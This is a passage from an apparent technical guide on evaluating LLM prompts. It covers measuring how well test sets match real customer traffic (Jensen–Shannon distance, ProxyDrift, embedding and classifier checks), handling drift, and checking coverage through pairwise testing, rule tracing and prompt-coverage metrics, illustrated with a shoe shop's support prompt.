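The drawback is that the set keeps growing. One of Lee and Kahng's participants wanted to hide examples whose replies never changed, and *AI Evals* recommends running tests less often, or retiring them, if they always pass. That saves money, but an example that has passed for a year would still catch the old fault if it came back. The shop's injury messages cost only a few pence per run, so they are worth keeping.

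### Published advice on mixing sources

The usual advice is to draw test examples from several sources. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, which the company now files under "Legacy APIs", suggests combining production data, historical data, expert-written examples and synthetic ones, and including typical, edge and adversarial cases. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises developers to use examples from real situations whenever possible, then add or invent rare cases that are costly to get wrong. It also recommends sampling logs on a schedule and sending ambiguous or costly cases to an expert.

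Others give synthetic examples a similar supporting role. GitHub uses them to fill gaps in production-like data but not to replace it. Husain and Shankar recommend them when there isn't enough traffic yet, or when a known failure rarely appears in real data. They advise developers to compare synthetic examples with real inputs as soon as they can, and say that synthetic data can't show how common a failure is. The comparisons of search queries support this advice.

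The advice is weaker on how to use the score. OpenAI's guide recommends including edge and adversarial cases in the test data, but it also recommends matching the data to real traffic. One set with one pass rate can't satisfy both recommendations, which is another reason to score the random sample from the logs separately.

Anthropic and *AI Evals* disagree about whether to write tests before the product exists. Anthropic favours it, partly because two engineers can read the same specification differently and writing a test forces them to settle it. *AI Evals* answers "Generally no", because developers can't anticipate how a language model will fail and should write tests for errors they have actually found. The evidence on invented inputs supports *AI Evals* when the aim is to find faults. Anthropic's argument still holds, because an invented message about boots worn indoors can settle what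 the rule should be even if no customer ever sends it.

Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a product have effects large enough for a small set to detect. That seems reasonable for a team deciding what to fix next, but such a set is a poor way to tell a manager how good the product is, because the current version has already failed every task in it.

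The same caution applies to target pass rates. *AI Evals* says a 70% pass rate may indicate a more meaningful test than 100%, because a test that everything passes isn't challenging the product. But the shop's developer could reach 70% just by adding difficult messages, so that rate wouldn't show that three in ten customers are getting bad replies.

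## Comparing a test set with real traffic

Once the shop's prompt has been in use with customers for a few months, the developer can compare the test set with the messages on file instead of guessing how far the examples are from real use. The comparison takes an afternoon.

### Comparing shares

The developer picks features that might affect the replies, such as topic, language and length. A short program can count words and recognise languages, and a model can sort messages by topic. The developer labels 1,000 random messages from last month and all 60 test examples, using the same model and instructions for both groups. Otherwise, the model might use "complaint" more freely for one group, and the comparison would show a difference that doesn't exist. Reading about 50 messages with their labels will show whether the model sorts them sensibly.

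Suppose the shares come out like this:

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Share of test set | Test share ÷ traffic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Refunds | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Complaints | 10% | 33% | 3.3 |
| In Spanish, any topic | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Under five words, any topic | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |

Complaints are overweight, short messages are scarce and Spanish is missing. Reweighting can correct for the surplus of complaints, but Spanish needs new examples.

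Developers should compare the full distribution of message lengths, since averages can hide a gap. In the Danish encyclopedia study by Hussain and Nielbo, median lengths were similar, at 5.5 words for real queries and 6 for synthetic keyword phrases, but 8.8% of the real queries were single words, compared with 0.2% of the synthetic phrases. Handling one-word messages badly would therefore barely lower a prompt's score on the synthetic set.

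A rough version of this check is possible before launch. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users and comparing them with the synthetic ones by topic, length, the documents they draw on, and whether the documents contain the answers. Nobody needs to write correct answers for this comparison.

### Jensen–Shannon distance

With three topics, the developer can judge the difference by eye. With 20 topics, or a comparison that runs every week, it helps to have one number. A common choice is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It takes the midpoint between the two sets of shares, measures how far each set is from that midpoint, and averages the two results:

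$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k o_k \log_2\frac{o_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + o_k}{2}.$$

Here $p_k$ is kind $k$'s share of traffic and $o_k$ is its share of the test set. A kind missing from one set adds nothing to that set's sum. The result is in bits and runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no kind in common. Its square root is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which also runs from 0 to 1.

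For the shop's three topics, the midpoints between the 60/30/10 split in traffic and the equal thirds in the test set are 46.7%, 31.7% and 21.7%. The sum for traffic is 0.218 − 0.023 − 0.112 = 0.083, and the sum for the test set is −0.162 + 0.025 + 0.207 = 0.070. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.076 bits, and the distance is its square root, about 0.28.

A smaller distance doesn't always mean a more useful test set. If the developer removed every complaint and kept order status and refunds in their correct two-to-one proportion, the distance would fall to 0.23, but the developer could no longer estimate how well the prompt handles complaints. The developer needs the table of shares as well as the distance, because only the table shows that complaints are missing.

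Two random samples from the same source also differ, so a distance above zero isn't evidence of skew. If the shop drew 60 messages at random, their topics would diverge from the traffic by about 0.006 bits on average, and by more than 0.018 bits about one time in twenty. The equal-thirds set diverges by 0.076 bits, well outside that range. But 0.076 bits wouldn't suggest skew in a set of 40 messages sorted into 20 equally common kinds, where a random sample diverges by about 0.11 bits on average. To find the baseline, the developer can draw several hundred random samples of the test set's size from the traffic and measure how far each one diverges from it.

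Kucia and Gawlik made a similar comparison for their chatbot in Warsaw. The topics of the generated questions and the students' questions diverged by 0.203 bits. When they drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full generated set, the divergence averaged 0.016 bits and was between 0.007 and 0.031 for 95% of the subsets. So chance explains very little of the gap between the generated questions and the students'.

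### When developers may not read the messages

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft compares test sets with traffic without letting its developers read what customers write. The system, ProxyDrift, monitors an assistant that creates and edits documents in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users.

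After each session, a language model inside the protected system reads the conversation and fills in a form with 21 dimensions. Seventeen need judgment, such as what the user wants, how formal the wording is and how urgent the request sounds. Software measures the other four: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of file attached. If the model enters a value that the form doesn't allow, the software returns the error and has the model retry, up to ten times. Only the completed form leaves the protected system. Every day, another program counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs.

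ProxyDrift then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between traffic and the test set on each dimension, because this measure is highly sensitive to categories that are common in one and absent from the other.

A distance of 0.28 is hard to interpret by itself, so ProxyDrift compares it with what chance would give. It shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times, measures the distance after each shuffle, and calculates an *alignment score*:

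$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{actual distance}}{\text{average distance after shuffling}}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the test set and the traffic have identical shares, and 0 means the test set is no closer to the traffic than a random reassignment of its own shares would be.

The last step is to combine the 21 scores. Experts weight each dimension by importance, and ProxyDrift reduces the weight of any dimension that repeats what others have already measured. Suppose the shop scores topic and mood, which its developer weights equally. As in the earlier example, 10% of messages are complaints, 15% of all messages are angry, and four in five complaints are angry. If anger is equally rare in the other topics, knowing a message's topic removes about 30% of the uncertainty about its mood. ProxyDrift multiplies that 30% by 0.8 and reduces mood's weight by the result, 24%, leaving 76%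 of the original weight. Without this discount, a team could raise its overall score by adding near-copies of a dimension on which it already does well.

ProxyDrift can also build a new test set from the counts. The usual way to make synthetic examples is to draw each dimension separately, which produces too many calm complaints. ProxyDrift measures how well each dimension predicts every other and links the dimensions into a tree, keeping the strongest links that don't form a loop. It draws a value for one dimension, then draws values for the linked dimensions according to how often they occur with that value. For the shop, after drawing "complaint", it might draw "angry" four times out of five. When a value is too rare to show what usually occurs with it, the sampler relies more on the overall shares. A language model then writes a request to fit each completed form. A tree of 21 dimensions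 keeps only 20 of the 210 possible links, so it preserves other dependencies only to the extent that they pass through those 20.

### How Microsoft's test sets compared

Levit and colleagues tested the system on requests to create Excel spreadsheets, using a week of traffic from April 2026. They count a combined score below one third as bad and a score of two thirds or more as good.

| Test set | Combined alignment score |
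|---|---|
| Existing hand-curated set | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, each dimension drawn separately | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, with dependencies kept | 0.917 |

The hand-curated set had grown over the product's lifetime, and its makers wanted it to exercise every function rather than mirror traffic. Its low score for similarity to traffic doesn't mean they did poor work, but its results shouldn't have been used to predict how the assistant would perform in real use. When a judging model rated the assistant's spreadsheets from 1 to 5, accuracy averaged 4.29 on the hand-curated set and 3.71 on the matched synthetic set, while reliability averaged 3.85 and 3.44.

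Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set inflated scores. That is plausible, but they didn't compare either set of ratings with the quality of replies in actual use, and the synthetic requests could have been harder for some other reason. For example, a form might call for a brief report with extensive detail, and no spreadsheet could satisfy the resulting request.

The synthetic sets' high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the sampler drew its values from the same shares used to calculate the score. The score covers one dimension at a time, so it doesn't reflect wrong combinations such as the surplus of calm complaints. This is probably why keeping the dependencies improved the score by only 0.02, even though keeping them is the more sensible way to build a test set.

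The comparison also depends on the labels. To check them, the researchers had a model write requests from 450 completed forms and then had the labelling model fill in new forms from those requests. At first the new forms often disagreed with the originals in consistent ways, so the researchers merged categories that the model confused, split others and rewrote definitions. The average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.28 to 0.16. Rare emotions such as curiosity still tended to be labelled "neutral". A test set could contain far too few uncertain users, and the comparison might miss this because the labelling model had labelled such users "neutral" in both the test set and the real traffic.

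### Why a balanced set scores zero

The correction for chance has a flaw that affects coverage sets. If a set is split 33/33/33, shuffling the proportions doesn't change them, so the average distance after shuffling equals the actual distance and the alignment score is 0.

This happens no matter how closely the test set matches the traffic. If the shop's traffic were 34% order status, 33% refunds and 33% complaints, a test set of equal thirds would match it almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.006, but would still score 0.

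A test set can score higher than another even when it is further from real traffic. A set split 90/5/5 has a distance of 0.32 from the shop's real traffic of 60/30/10, compared with 0.28 for equal thirds. But the 90/5/5 set scores higher, at 0.41, because most ways of shuffling its shares put the 90% on refunds or complaints, which is much further from the traffic. A team trying to maximise the score would therefore choose it over equal thirds, even though it contains very few complaints.

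The hand-curated Excel set would have lost points for this reason alone on any dimension where it was roughly balanced, which may explain some of its low score. Shuffling also doesn't account for the size of the test set. It tests whether the large shares are in the right categories, whereas drawing random samples from the traffic tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For a team with one test set, the plain distance and the random-sample baseline are easier to understand and interpret correctly.

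### Comparing texts without labels

Both the table of shares and ProxyDrift need somebody to name the dimensions. Two other checks work directly on the text.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer can calculate embeddings for the test examples and a sample of traffic, then check whether the two groups occupy the same regions. A measure called MAUVE does this by dividing the space of embeddings into cells and comparing the share of each group in each cell. It gives a score near 1 for matching groups and near 0 for very different ones.

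Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used MAUVE to compare groups of WildChat messages, with 1,000 messages from each group. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Messages from different periods averaged 0.54, messages from different types of user 0.61, and messages from different places only 0.05. Language may explain part of the difference between places, because one of the sample messages from Paris is in French, although the researchers had meant to keep only English. Perplexity, by contrast, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, barely distinguished the shifted groups from random samples.

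A simpler embedding check is to find the nearest neighbour of each test example. Suppose the developer mixes 40 test examples with 400 messages from traffic. If the test examples are like the traffic, each one's nearest neighbour will be another test example about 9% of the time. If this happens 60% of the time, the test examples form their own clusters. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) turns this kind of count into a formal test for samples of different sizes, though it applies the test mainly to text written by models.

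The other check is to train a classifier to distinguish test examples from traffic, then try it on texts that weren't in its training data. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. The usual score is the *AUC*, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen test example as more test-like than a randomly chosen message from traffic. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

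*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions for testing how well models search the Korean web, shows how to investigate why a classifier can tell two sets of questions apart. It contains 300 questions written by people and 100 synthetic ones, and a classifier using embeddings separated them with an AUC of 0.89. The researchers then trained classifiers on simpler properties of the questions. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.79, topic alone gave 0.78, and length, topic and type of reasoning together gave 0.83. A developer could therefore see most of the difference by tabulating the share of questions with each property, and could correct it by adding shorter questions and changing the mix of topics.

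### What a difference in text means for the score

A classifier can find a difference that has no effect on the model's replies. If the shop's developer ends every invented message with a full stop and customers rarely do, a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, yet the model might reply to both in the same way when given prompt A.

Synthetic text can be useful even when a classifier can tell it from real text. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) generated notes like those that social workers write about clients, and a classifier told these from real notes with an AUC of 0.97. They also trained a model on the synthetic notes to identify each client's most urgent need. On real notes, it reached 83% of the score of a model trained on real ones, compared with 51% for a model trained on notes from a simpler generator.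 That is still a sizeable loss, and the study tested the synthetic notes as training data, not as test examples.

Embedding distance is no better at predicting harm. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares programs that detect AI-written text, trained on one model's output and tested on output from other models. The programs did worst on text whose embeddings were closest to their training data, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

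Passing such a check isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the judge. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, a simple trained classifier told real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. The studies used different simulators, so the judge only partly explains the difference in results, but a classifier learns from thousands of examples and can combine many small clues.

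Levit and colleagues asked a language model, with no training for the task, to tell 100 human requests from 100 synthetic ones. It was right 54% of the time, and they describe the two kinds as indistinguishable to the model. But it called nearly everything human, including 84% of the synthetic requests. When they listed typical signs of synthetic text, such as overly polished grammar, accuracy rose to 65%. A trained classifier might well have done better.

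*Validating Search Query Simulations* (2026) separates two questions that these studies tend to mix: whether simulated queries look like real ones, and whether they lead to the same results. The second matters more for choosing a prompt. If the developer has even 50 real messages with good expected answers, they can learn more from running two prompts on both sets and comparing the gap between the prompts on each set than from another measure of similarity. The classifier can still help the developer decide what to inspect. They can read the 20 test examples it identifies most easily and ask whether their oddities could change a reply.

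### Features that nobody chose

A sceptic could object that matching real traffic on the chosen dimensions doesn't prove that a test set matches it on others. Suppose the shop's test set matches the traffic exactly on topic, language, length and mood, but a quarter of real messages mention two orders and none of the test examples do. If a prompt succeeds on 90% of messages about one order and 40% of messages about two, its success rate will be 90% on the test set but 77.5% on real traffic. Adding a dimension for the number of orders would fix this case, but the sceptic could raise the same objection about another dimension.

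Test messages can match real ones word for word and the test can still be unlike real use. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked the chatbots set questions from their own accounts. The chatbots' answers varied more than when the researchers sent the same questions directly to the models, because the chatbots adapt to what they know about each user. If the shop's application adds a customer's past orders to the prompt, the test examples need realistic past orders too.

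The objection is right about test sets built to match a list of feature shares, as in ProxyDrift, because nothing in the method makes the unlisted features match too. The objection is much weaker for a random sample of traffic, which matches the source, apart from chance differences, on every recorded feature, including those nobody has thought of. For such a sample, the comparison mainly catches mistakes, such as a program skipping messages with attachments. Classifiers and embeddings can also reveal some unlisted features in a set that somebody wrote, because they don't start from the list.

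A developer can also find out which features are worth matching. Levit and colleagues linked the dimensions on their forms to 5,293 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users gave to generated documents. Seven dimensions reliably helped predict the rating, including the type of request, the subject, the user's emotion and the number of words, but the best of them removed less than 3% of the uncertainty about whether a user would be satisfied. Individual values were more informative. Users whose requests sounded frustrated clicked thumbs-down 93% of the time, compared with 73% overall, and 51% of requests for summaries received a thumbs-up, compared with 27% overall.

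Such figures can guide both testing and repairs. For questions about existing spreadsheets, the team added dimensions for whether the answer depended on a formula, a filter, a chart or the cells' styling. Users seemed somewhat less satisfied with answers that depended on any of the four, though each difference could have been due to chance. The engineers investigated and found that the software had been leaving out details such as formulas and sort order when it passed a spreadsheet to the model. After they restored these details, 8 of 20 replies that users had disliked became satisfactory. The sample is tiny, but the fault was real, and the team found it without having to read a large body of private messages.

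Satisfaction ratings only partly resolve the objection. They can be used to rank the dimensions on the form, but not to find one that is missing. People who click on ratings differ from those who don't, and a frustrated tone may result from an earlier bad reply. A feature can also predict satisfaction without affecting the choice between two prompts, for example if frustrated customers dislike both prompts' replies equally.

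### What privacy rules leave to work with

Removing names is often not enough to make messages safe to share. Lin and colleagues point out that the sequence of events, services and dates in a client's notes can identify the client even without a name. So they kept the original notes on their own machines and sent an outside model only invented facts and, as examples of style, 146 real notes with personal details removed. When they checked the synthetic notes for copied phrases, 13 of the 210,039 different ten-word sequences also occurred in the real notes.

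A form with 21 entries carries less risk than a message, but an unusual combination of entries, such as a rare language, an uncommon subject and an odd type of attachment, could still identify one person. Totals are safer than individual forms. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which studies conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that combine data from more than 200 users.

The shop could store a monthly count of messages by topic, language and length, and merge any group with only a handful of customers. After the shop deleted the messages, the developer could still use the counts to compare this September with last March, but nobody could add a dimension or correct a wrong label.

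### How a fixed test set ages

A test set that matched the traffic in March may not match it in September. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual patterns of drift. A sudden change might follow the shop's first delivery to Spain. In a gradual change, old and new kinds of message alternate until the new ones replace the old. In an incremental change, the messages pass through intermediate stages. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, such as questions about gift wrapping every December, so December's traffic is best compared with last December's.

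*Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows how quickly Bing Copilot traffic changed over six months in 2024. Simple requests to look something up fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and more demanding research from 12.7% to 19.2%, while requests to find a particular website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. With all other purposes counted as one group, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two periods is about 0.16. By the end of September, a random test set from April would therefore have been more than half as far from real traffic as the shop's equal thirds were.

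The mix shifted mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. Individual users hardly changed their habits in that time. A developer who wants early warning of such a shift could therefore compare the messages of new customers with those of existing ones, and repeat the check after an advertising campaign or a launch in another country.

No single interval for comparing a test set with real traffic is right for every system. ProxyDrift updates its counts daily and generates new test data weekly. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, draw a new benchmark from about 100,000 queries each month to match the release schedule at their company, T-Tech. A shop with 1,000 messages a month would see mostly noise in a daily comparison. Checking monthly, and after any event that might bring different customers or questions, seems enough.

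Frequent checks also raise false alarms. A team that tests 21 dimensions every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one a week when nothing has changed. Pullu and colleagues found an extreme case at Trendyol, a Turkish online shop, where they added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows. A test that examined each column separately raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because some columns were almost identification numbers. The shop's developer would make the same mistake by treating the order number as a feature, since order numbers never repeat from one month to the next. A test of all the columns together detected strong drift 80% of the time with 3% false alarms, but neither it nor the next-best test could reliably detect changes that affected about half a percent of rows or fewer. The study used columns of data rather than messages,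 but a new kind of injury report could easily be that rare.

Asking plain questions about text may be the best way to monitor it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes an experiment with restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned atmosphere jumped from 52% to 88%. A method that learned to use the question of whether a review mentions the atmosphere detected the change almost as fast as one set up in advance to detect it. Another method, which measured movement in the embeddings towards sample texts about atmosphere, was surprisingly slow even though the samples specified the right topic from the start.

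### Refreshing the set without losing comparisons

When the check shows drift, the obvious remedy is to draw new examples. A random sample keeps each kind of request in proportion but can be repetitive. At T-Tech, more than 200 internal applications send requests built from fixed templates, so a random sample contained many near-copies. Choosing the most varied requests removed the copies, but the mix of applications then differed greatly from that in the traffic, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.68. Tsymboi and colleagues compromised by giving each template a number of places in the sample proportional to the square root of its traffic, so a template with 100 times as many requests as another gets ten times as many places. This sample was as varied as the most varied alternative, and the distance fell to 0.28.

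They say this improves coverage without making the sample less representative, which seems too generous. On the scale used here, 0.28 is about as far as the shop's equal thirds are from its traffic. Their sample is good for testing, but its overall score needs reweighting before it can be used as a forecast.

Scores on new examples also can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. Suppose prompt A scored 84% on the March set, and a new prompt scores 82% on a set from September. The new prompt looks worse, but the September messages may be harder. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same systems on both versions of a benchmark. If prompt A now scores 78% on the September set, the new prompt is four points better on current traffic, and prompt A's score fell six points because the examples changed.

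*FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent events, recommends keeping the old questions, adding new ones and reporting a separate score for each set. For the shop, only the September score forecasts performance on future messages, but the March messages can still serve as regression tests.

Grading standards can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. During 2024, voters became more likely to reject an answer of a given quality outright, but their preferences between answers showed no such trend. The researchers recommend keeping some fixed items in the evaluation and measuring how their ratings change. The shop could save 20 replies from March and mix them, unmarked, into the batch its staff grade in September to see whether grading has become stricter.

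## Checking coverage when there is no traffic to compare with

A shop that hasn't launched its prompt has no traffic to compare with its 40 examples. The developer can't tell how well the examples match real use, but can still look for things that none of them test. The developer can list the features that messages can have and look for missing combinations, or check that each rule in the prompt has an example. A program can also measure how much the examples differ from one another and pick new ones that are unlike the rest.

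### Combinations of features

Suppose the developer lists four features: topic (refund, exchange or late parcel), language (English or Spanish), item (full price or sale) and length (under five words or longer). These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and the developer ticks each one that has an example. If all 40 messages are in English, at least the 12 Spanish combinations stay unticked.

Twenty-four boxes are manageable, but every new feature multiplies the total. The earlier list of ten topics, four languages, three lengths and two tones gave 240 combinations. Adding three yes-or-no features, such as whether the message includes an order number, would make that 1,920. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested assistants for drivers. Their list for navigation requests had 13 features and 11.7 million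 combinations, and the one for controlling windows, lights and heating had 18 features and 1.87 billion. At five seconds per test, trying every combination would take nearly two years for navigation and about 300 years for car control.

Software testers avoid this with *pairwise testing*, which requires only that any two values of different features appear together in at least one test. For the shop's 24 combinations, six messages are enough:

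| Message | Topic | Language | Item | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | English | Full price | Under five words |
| 2 | Refund | Spanish | Sale | Longer |
| 3 | Exchange | English | Full price | Longer |
| 4 | Exchange | Spanish | Sale | Under five words |
| 5 | Late parcel | English | Sale | Under five words |
| 6 | Late parcel | Spanish | Full price | Longer |

Each message contains six pairs of values, such as "Spanish" with "sale", and together the six messages contain all 30 possible pairs. The reduction is greater for longer lists. The shop's 1,920 combinations contain only 242 pairs, and 40 well-chosen messages cover them all. At least 40 are needed because ten topics and four languages make 40 pairs, and each message contains only one of those. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a factory system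 with 20 controls and ten settings for each. It has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but fewer than 200 tests cover every pair.

As with synthetic examples, the developer must first rule out impossible combinations, such as a late parcel for a customer who has never ordered anything. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 34 valid combinations, in which nine tests cover every valid pair. Programs such as ACTS and PICT can build these tables.

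Pairs are a sensible target for ordinary software because most faults need only one or two conditions. Kuhn and his colleagues mention a medical ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. In the studies they review, single values or pairs caused between two thirds and more than 95% of faults. For one web server, about 40% of failures needed one condition, another 30% needed two, and almost 90% needed three or fewer. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the American standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, though that doesn't guarantee finding every fault.

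The developer can also measure how much a pairwise set leaves out. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set. The shop's six messages cover all 30 pairs but only 24 of 44 triples, or 55%. None of the six messages is a short refund request about a sale item, so testing with them won't show whether the model would respond to "refund sale boots" by offering the customer her money back, which would break the rule that sale items can only be exchanged.

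### Whether the interaction rule holds for prompts

Sorokin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing feature values for tests of language-model applications. One method tried to cover every combination of four values, and the other drew values at random. In both cases, a model turned the values into a driver's request. Each method had two hours per run, and the researchers tested each system with three models.

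On an open-source car-control assistant, the combinations exposed an average of 57 failures, compared with 25 for random selection. The methods were about equal on two navigation assistants and on a prototype from the carmaker BMW, where the combinations averaged 138 failures and random selection 144. The combinations' additional failures on the open-source assistant were less varied. When the researchers took equal numbers of failures from each method, those from the combinations covered 28% of the types of failure on that system, compared with 54% for random selection.

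These counts depend on a judging model, which agreed fairly well with people on car control (an F1 of 0.96) but less well on navigation (0.71). Still, they give little reason to expect the interaction rule to work as well for prompts as for ventilators. A ventilator with the two faulty settings fails however the nurse entered them, but a model may answer one long Spanish message about a refund for a sale item correctly and another wrongly because of a phrase that nobody listed. A tick in the table therefore means only that the developer has tried one message of that sort.

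The table is still an easy way to notice omissions, particularly when its features could plausibly affect the reply. Difficulty can be one such feature. Some of the practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed, who were building tools that turn questions into database queries, sorted their examples into easy, medium and hard.

The order of items within a message can also affect a model's answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues rearranged the four answer options in multiple-choice questions. Six of the 24 possible orders are enough to put any three options in every relative order. For some questions, at least half of the rearrangements changed the answer given by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The shop could use the same six orders to test a message in which a customer asks four things.

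### Tracing examples to the prompt's rules

Instead of inventing a list of features, the developer can use one that already exists, the prompt itself. The shop's prompt has five main rules:

| Rule | Example that tests it |
|---|---|
| Customers may return unworn goods within 30 days | A return on day 31 |
| Sale items can only be exchanged | A refund request for sale boots |
| Replies have at most four sentences | A message with six separate questions |
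| Replies must not promise a refund date | A customer who needs the exact day because her rent is due |
| Messages about injuries or lawyers get only a code | None |

Four of the five rules have an example, so coverage is 80%, and the developer knows to write an example for the fifth rule next. The rules on length and refund dates apply to every reply, so any message tests them, but some messages test them only weakly. For example, a customer who asks only about opening hours gives the model no reason to write five sentences, so the prompt would pass even if the model mostly ignored the length limit.

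*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates this work. A language model reads the prompt and lists the requirements for a valid input and the rules every output must follow. It then writes tests for each rule and records which rule each test belongs to. It also reverses each rule and writes tests for the reversed version. For example, reversing the shop's rule about refund dates gives "the reply must promise a refund date", which readily suggests the customer with the rent to pay.

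The researchers tried the tool on 22 prompts with four models. For comparison, they asked a model to write varied and challenging tests without first extracting any rules. The tests based on rules led to more outputs that broke the prompt's instructions than the comparison tests did on all four models. Tests based on reversed rules led to such outputs more often than tests based on the original rules.

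About 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompts. The others can also be useful, because the model sometimes made up a rule where the prompt had a gap. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles didn't cover articles that fit two categories. If the tool listed "shoes worn indoors count as worn" among the shop's rules, the developer would discover that the prompt doesn't cover indoor wear.

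The tool's automatic grading is seriously limited for a shop because the judging model checks whether the output complies with the prompt without being given the input. If a customer bought her boots 31 days ago, a reply wrongly telling her that she can still return them might pass, so the developer has to add the correct answers. The tool also doesn't handle prompts for conversations with several turns.

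### Measuring coverage by surprise

Sharma and colleagues wrote each test for a particular rule, so they can link the two. Working out which parts of a prompt an existing test covers is harder. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (July 2026) propose a way to do this. Their method is a counterpart to *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

It relies on two properties of language models. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a word with a low probability is, in the technical sense, surprising. A model also calculates *attention* weights, which control how much each part of the text influences the result. The method has four steps:

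1. Split the prompt into separate requirements, roughly one per sentence.
2. Give a model the whole prompt and one test, ask whether the test follows from the requirements, and measure how surprising the answer "yes" is.
3. Raise the attention weights on one requirement and measure the surprise again.
4. If the surprise has fallen by more than a set amount, count that requirement as covered.

In symbols, a test $T$ covers requirement $R_i$ if

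$$H(T \mid R_i^{+}) - H(T \mid R) < \tau,$$

where $H$ is the surprise, $R$ is the full set of requirements, $R_i^{+}$ means the same set with extra attention on requirement $i$, and $\tau$ is a threshold of zero or slightly less. With surprise measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, a rise in the probability of "yes" from 60% to 80% lowers the surprise from 0.51 to 0.22. If $\tau$ were −0.1, this fall of 0.29 would be large enough. Prompt coverage is then

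$$\frac{\text{number of requirements covered by at least one test}}{\text{number of requirements}}.$$

One of the paper's examples is a prompt asking for a program that takes two whole numbers, $n$ and $m$. The program must average all the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, round the result and convert it to binary, and return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. One test checks that 1 and 5 give 3 in binary, and another that 7 and 13 give 10 in binary. Both cover the averaging and rounding requirements. Only a test with 7 and 5, which should give −1, covers the remaining requirement. Without it, prompt coverage is two out of three.

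Code coverage can miss this gap. Suppose a model writes the program but leaves out the case where $n$ is greater than $m$, so that given 7 and 5, the program returns zero instead of −1. The first two tests run every line the model did write, so code coverage is still 100%.

To see whether the measure helps find faults, Tambon and colleagues collected 88 faulty programs from HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench, two sets of programming problems. The existing tests had missed all of these faults. A small model then wrote more tests, guided either by a list of uncovered requirements or by the faulty program with its unused lines marked.

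| Guidance for the new tests | Faults found, HumanEval+ | Faults found, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered requirements | 43 of 88 (49%) | 39 of 68 (57%) |
| Unused lines of code | 16 of 88 (18%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |

The improvement is large, but the coverage measure may not account for all of it. A model that sees a faulty program may write tests that expect the faulty output. Results on HumanEval+ suggest this happened, since the tests guided by code made 61% of the faulty programs behave differently from correct ones but identified only 18% as wrong. The researchers didn't compare either approach with giving the model the original prompt and asking for more tests, which would show how much the list of uncovered requirements adds.

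The measure also depends on the model that calculates it. With three tests on HumanEval+, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by 39 percentage points when one model measured the coverage, but by 15 points when another did. The threshold was tuned on a small set of examples. The method also needs a model whose attention weights the developer can change, which excludes the closed models that many products use.

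### From tests of code to customers' messages

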